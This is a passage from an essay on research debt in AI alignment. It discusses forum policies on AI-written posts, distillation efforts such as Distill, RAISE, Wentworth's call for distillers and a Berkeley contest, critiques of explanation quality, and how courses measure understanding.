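Reading lists are shorter because they rely on one person's taste. The Alignment Forum page links to Neel Nanda's annotated list of favorite interpretability papers, which Nanda calls "extremely opinionated", and to researcher Vanessa Kosoy's list for a mathematical approach to alignment. A newcomer will probably get more from such a list than from 800 links, but may take longer to discover work its author dislikes. The annotations are the most useful part because they often provide a one-sentence summary that the paper lacks.

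### AI-written research and AI-made explanations

Language models make it easier to produce text that looks like research. In March 2025 the moderators of LessWrong reported getting more posts that seemed to be at least partly AI-written. They banned AI text from first-time writers and told everybody else to spend at least one minute on every 50 words. At that rate, a 2,000-word post requires at least 40 minutes of the author's time. Reading it takes about eight minutes, so six readers together still spend more time on it than the author had to.

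LessWrong has since tightened its rules. AI-written text must now go in labeled blocks, and software automatically rejects posts that look too much like unlabeled AI writing. Light editing by AI is still allowed. The moderators' main argument is that a post should express what its author believes, and that AI editing often changes the meaning by adding qualifiers or swapping words. Such changes are a serious danger in a technical draft. If a model replaces "latent" with "feature" to avoid repetition, it undoes the author's work on terminology, even if the new sentence reads better.

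The EA Forum, an effective altruism site with many posts on AI safety, chose a milder policy. Since July 2026 it has used detection software to label posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, and it lets readers decide for themselves. Its moderators say many posts look worth reading but contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas. Neither forum's policy includes a count of such posts.

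One commenter there objected that the labels target the wrong thing, because people can defer to an AI's bad research and then write it up in their own words. This seems right about noise. A padded post wastes just as much time whoever wrote it, and asking for its claim in one sentence will expose it either way. The labels may still help readers who have found that AI-written posts are rarely worth their time.

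The same technology might also help people keep up. In *Distilling Research at Scale*, an essay for the Topos Institute, Oderinwale (2025) argues that explaining research has fallen behind producing it, and proposes "cognitive compilers", tools that translate technical work into accessible forms. One proposal is a collection of interactive explanations that any author could embed in a paper, so that nobody has to explain a common method from scratch. These explanations take a lot of work to make. Oderinwale says that each article in Distill required a subject specialist, a visualization expert and a web developer.

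Oderinwale doesn't mention language models, but they could make such a project much cheaper. LessWrong's editor already lets models write interactive widgets into posts, which covers much of the web developer's job. Replacing the subject specialist is harder. One LessWrong author dictated a long series of explanations, had the model Claude clean up the transcripts, and was happy with the result when it was two-thirds done. The author then reread the text, found it "basically useless", and rewrote nearly every sentence by hand. The author mostly blamed the dictation, which had left out steps that other readers would need and that Claude's cleanup didn't add.

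Olah and Carter's model of interpretive labor also shows how added volume could cancel the benefit. If each of N researchers writes k papers, and each paper takes b hours to understand, keeping up costs each person

kb(N − 1) hours.

If AI explanations halve b but AI writing tools double k, nobody saves any reading time.

Readers can avoid adding to the volume of writing by asking a model to explain a paper privately. This is probably the most useful thing language models do about research debt at present, but it leaves the debt in place. Each reader has to ask for and check their own explanation, and beginners are the least able to notice a mistake. If many people need the same explanation, it would be better for a specialist to check one good answer and add it to the paper or a wiki.

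## What happened when alignment researchers tried to reduce the debt

Olah and Carter think that hardly anyone reworks existing research because people who want to do it get almost no support. They acknowledge in *Research Debt* that some researchers want their work to look difficult, but they say most good ones don't seem to care about this and would rather spend their time on new results. Many people want to rework existing research, but they have no career path, nowhere to learn and few role models, and their colleagues don't see the result as a real contribution to research.

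If that is right, recognition, money and training should produce many more good explanations. Several groups, mostly in alignment, have since tried to provide this support, but the results have been disappointing.

### A journal for explanations

Distill's editors set out to get authors academic credit for explanations and interactive articles. They thought publishing this work in a journal could make that possible.

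When Distill (2021) announced a hiatus of a year or more, its editors wrote that the journal had done little to change how seriously most institutions took the kind of work it published. Open-minded institutions already valued a good article wherever it appeared, and publication in Distill did not persuade conservative ones. The editors now thought the main obstacle to such work was the effort it took and the rare mix of scientific and design skills it required. Olah, who co-wrote "Research Debt", helped draft the announcement, so it partly reflects a change in his own view.

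The editors were volunteers with other jobs, and they often spent 50 hours or more improving a single early article, enough time to write a short article of their own. Several of them burned out. They also had to mentor authors whose articles they might later reject, and their advice often came after an author had settled the article's basic structure.

This is evidence against relying on a prestigious venue, but it supports the essay's call for paid jobs. It also comes from a kind of article that takes an unusual amount of work to produce. A plain-text explanation of an alignment paper doesn't need interactive diagrams, so it should take much less.

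### RAISE, a course written from scratch

Less than three months after the essay came out, a bachelor's student in the Netherlands started a project to distill the whole field of AI safety. In a LessWrong post, *Announcing AASAA* (2017), the student linked to the essay and complained that newcomers had to learn each concept from the paper that introduced it. The plan was to create an open online course and then persuade universities to teach the subject. According to LessWrong's *Road To AI Safety Excellence*, the project later took that name, or RAISE for short.

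More than 80 people volunteered to write lessons, but most didn't turn up consistently. The fundraising post *Raising funds to establish a new AI safety charity* reported that the project had finished one pilot lesson after nine months. The project then began paying people. The founder recalls in *RAISE post-mortem* that it could afford only about one full-time worker on a low wage, and never had more than two months' funding at a time. The founder spent nearly all their time on overhead and had little left for reviewing the lessons. Work sped up after the team moved into the EA Hotel, where lodging was free, and grew to about four full-time people.

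The launch announcement, *RAISE is launching their MVP*, described two series of weekly lessons. The team distilled one from papers on inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system infers what people want from how they behave, and adapted the other largely from posts by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It described its work as "paying our research debt" and planned to interview learners in depth about where they were most confused.

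In April 2019 RAISE tested the course on learners and got no positive result. *Our plan for 2019-2020*, its report on the trial, blamed a bad design. There were few participants and the results varied widely, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The team also hadn't tested anyone's knowledge beforehand, partly because its funder had set a one-month deadline. Without an earlier score, a learner's 70% after the course could be a large gain from 30% or a small one from 65%.

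RAISE closed that June. Leong (2019), in *Why were people skeptical about RAISE?*, attributed the closure to the failed study, but the founder said RAISE closed because a major AI safety organization had stopped its experimental funding and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on AI risk, had turned down an application. An insider also told the founder that the field already had plenty of low-quality research, and that making research-level understanding easier to reach wouldn't help. This seems too pessimistic, because strong researchers also lose time to bad explanations.

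Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a more serious criticism. He replied to Leong that nobody on the team seemed to have done alignment research or to have the technical background they were trying to teach. He thought this had led them to teach obvious things instead of useful ones. This fits the essay's warning that a field can't hand distillation over to less skilled outsiders.

In November 2021 the founder added another explanation to the *RAISE post-mortem*. A new Cambridge course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, looked likely to succeed, and the important difference seemed to be that it used existing material. The founder thought this made a course orders of magnitude easier to produce, and was "honestly perplexed" that nobody involved with RAISE had thought of it.

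The lesson may not apply to every period, since there was probably less good material to choose from in 2017. Choosing readings also deals with only one of the four faults, noise. It helps newcomers decide what to read, but it doesn't make a badly explained paper any easier to read.

### The call for distillers

In *Call For Distillers* (2022), Wentworth proposed two jobs. An *independent distiller* chooses published research and explains its motivation, central intuition and intended uses, with new examples. Wentworth's model was Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about alignment and had lectured for RAISE. An *adjunct distiller* works with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up their thinking. Mark Xu had done this with Christiano and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher.

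An adjunct saves researchers time and can speed up their research by supplying good examples. Adjuncts also seem well placed to learn how researchers have developed their ideas beyond what they've published, which independent distillers never see. But an adjunct has to find a researcher to work with, while independent distillers can start whenever they like. Wentworth expected independent distillers to be limited mainly by their skill at inventing examples and finding the intuitive story in a mathematical argument. Distillers also have to do interpretive labor for both the researcher and the reader, so that neither has to work hard.

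Wentworth believed that Xu, the best example of an adjunct distiller, had taken the role as a step toward technical research rather than as a lasting career.

People disagree about whether explaining research should be a specialist's job. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt saw possible value in having some researchers produce new ideas while others carefully distill them. A commenter on *Announcing AASAA* said that the best explanations they knew came from researchers who explained things part-time, and suggested making researchers spend half their time on it. Another commenter replied that this is how universities end up with teachers who hate teaching.

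### A contest and a practicum

The effective altruism group at UC Berkeley responded to Wentworth's call with a contest for students. *Calling for Student Submissions* offered a top prize of $2,500 and required entrants to explain a piece of alignment research more clearly and add a new example or application. Students at 26 universities sent in 48 entries, not counting revisions and duplicates, and 17 entries won money.

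Five judges who worked in alignment scored the entries, with two judges for each. Their criteria cover most of the four faults.

| Fault | Contest criteria that address it |
|---|---|
| Poor exposition | Clarity of presentation, accessibility |
| Undigested ideas | Depth of understanding, originality of insight |
| Bad abstractions and notation | None |
| Noise | Concision |

The judges also gave each entry an overall rating and could add as many points as they liked for anything exceptional. An entry could therefore keep a confusing term from the original paper without losing points under any specific criterion.

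The announcement had also listed rigor as a criterion, but the final rubric left it out. One commenter had worried that an entry might read well but contain subtle misunderstandings that only a specialist would notice. Having judges from the field reduced this risk, but the contest didn't test whether beginners understood the entries.

The organizer valued the contest mainly for the promising students it found. After feedback from Wentworth, the organizer concluded that the winner was at about the right level for an alignment research training program. The evidence about readers was much weaker, since only the organizer and a couple of other people said the entries had helped them.

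*Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* described plans for a six-week training course for three to five groups, each with three or four participants and a facilitator. Participants would spend the first two weeks learning why distillations are useful and how to structure one. They would practice understanding difficult material in the third week and write during the next two. In the last week, they would review how well their ideas about good explanations had worked.

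The organizers admitted they weren't sure what makes a distillation great. One applicant found the plan too theoretical and suggested that participants write something short in the first week, then revise it after feedback. This seems like good advice, because under the original plan participants would finish only one piece in six weeks. The organizers don't appear to have published any results, so it isn't clear whether the course improved anyone's writing.

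### Why many distillations were weak

Raemon later commented on *Call For Distillers* that some of the wave of distillations were great but many were mediocre, and that he had begun to flinch on seeing "distillation" in a title. People often write explanations to learn a subject, which is sensible, but most of them aren't skilled yet. The campaign to reduce research debt therefore added noise, which made good distillations harder to find.

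Raemon didn't think this refuted Wentworth, who had asked for skilled distillers, not just more distillations. The contest's organizer could also reply that explanations weren't the main goal, since the announcement put recruiting students first and mentioned useful distillations last, only as a possibility. But student exercises can help with recruiting without appearing alongside work intended for researchers.

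Rice made a more basic objection within two months of the call. In Rice's view, almost nobody knows how to explain things well, and even people who sometimes succeed can't do it reliably, so encouragement and money will mostly produce mediocre explanations. Rice compared explaining to writing mathematical proofs. Bright high school students are bad at both, but a university course can reliably teach them to write proofs, and nobody has an equally reliable way to teach explanation. Mentors can help, but they reach few people and often can't say what makes their own explanations good. Rice therefore wanted people to study explanation as a science.

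Wentworth broadly agreed, and said the call hadn't addressed the main bottleneck. But Rice had granted that money could work if funders could identify the few great explainers, and Wentworth thought identifying them should be unusually easy, because explanations are public and people with little expertise can judge them. The main danger is that readers may think they have understood when they haven't, but they can check by trying to use what they learned.

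Adam Shimi, a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, also replied to Rice. Shimi said that most distillations on LessWrong, including many of Shimi's own, had taught their authors something but were useless to most other people. Shimi added that alignment was particularly hard to distill, for epistemological reasons that Shimi would explain in a future post.

That post may be Shimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, which came out soon afterwards, although it never mentions distillation. It describes six assumptions that scientists and engineers often make and that Shimi thinks are unsafe for very powerful AI:

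- The problem has known limits, such as the heaviest load a bridge must carry.
- Researchers can observe the thing they are studying.
- They can try again after a failure.
- They can predict the future by averaging over what the system might do now.
- They can study the system in isolation.
- The system reacts to interventions in a straightforward way.

If these assumptions fail, alignment could well be harder to explain. Readers who know how engineers improve rockets will expect AI developers to test, fail and try again, so comparing AI to rockets will mislead them if the first AI failure could be a catastrophe. It is also hard to give a concrete example of a system that doesn't exist yet. But these difficulties mainly affect research on future systems. A paper about superposition in an existing model should be no harder to explain than other work in machine learning.

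### What the four faults leave out

Rice's criticism also applies to using the four faults as a checklist, because knowing that an idea is undigested doesn't tell a writer how to digest it. *Exposition as science* offers more practical advice, such as imagining a reader with much less background than the real one, as if writing a children's picture book, or telling a story about how someone might have discovered the idea.

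Rice also suggests choosing one kind of text and trying to write the best existing example of it. Rice tried this with solutions to Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I* and finished about a third of the exercises. The solutions often included several proofs and a section on how to think about the problem, and Rice paid for an independent review. Nobody has tested how well these methods work.

The items also overlap. Suppose a draft uses "deception" both for a model that lies on purpose and for one that repeats a mistake from its training data. A reviewer could call this a bad term, an undigested idea or poor exposition. Counting this one fault three times would make the draft look worse than a draft with three separate faults if the reviewer noticed only two of them. Adding up a draft's faults therefore makes little sense, and the reviewer should look for the one that causes the others.

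A bigger gap is that the checklist has no item on whether a claim is true. Lipton and Steinhardt also list four faults, but theirs have more to do with how well the evidence supports a paper's claims.

| Lipton and Steinhardt's fault | One of their examples | Closest of Olah and Carter's faults |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting speculation as explanation | A paper credited a training technique's success to an effect it never clearly defined | None |
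| Not identifying what caused an improvement | Gains that researchers credited to new network designs came from better-tuned settings | None |
| "Mathiness", or using mathematics to impress instead of clarify | The paper on Adam, a popular training method, included a theorem that didn't cover the method's main use, and its proof was wrong | Poor exposition |
| Misuse of language | "Deconvolution" came to refer to a different operation | Bad abstractions and notation |

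The training technique in the table's first example is batch normalization. Its inventors said it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in a network's pattern of activity during training. They never specified how to measure these changes, and other research suggests the explanation may be wrong. Yet a later paper described the problem as "well-known". If the original paper had explained internal covariate shift more clearly and memorably, it would have done better on Olah and Carter's list and might have spread the mistake faster.

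Lipton and Steinhardt recommend that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system to work. They also praise a paper that kept its speculation in a separate section labeled "Motivation". An alignment checklist should include both ideas, because a developer might use an explanation of a model's behavior to decide whether the model is safe to release.

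They are wary of applying such standards mechanically. Overworked reviewers may fall back on a "check-list" mentality and reward formulaic papers over ambitious ones. They would rather an author break the rules than leave an idea unshared.

### Recent courses and what they measure

People who want to learn about AI safety now have many more courses available than RAISE's founder did. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety runs a free online course based on its own textbook, and Edson (2025), in *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, invited political scientists to join the winter group. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) taught a course at Harvard in fall 2025 and said he would consider it a great success if its graduates went on to work in AI safety. Motivated students might reach that reasonable goal even if the explanations were bad.

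Other courses collect more direct evidence of understanding. *Announcement Learning Theory Online Course* asks participants to commit to solving all the questions set over six weeks. Their answers can show what they can do, but not how much of it they learned from the course. Students on a discussion-based AI safety course in Japan reported their confidence in planning safety evaluations, but confidence is a weak substitute for a test, as the experiment on scientific abstracts showed.

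None of these courses seems to have published a comparison of what learners understood before and after taking them. Testing a single distillation would be easier. A researcher could randomly give newcomers either the original paper or the new explanation, allow everyone the same time, and ask them to apply the idea to a case that neither text mentions. With enough readers, this wouldn't require a test beforehand, which RAISE had no time to run.
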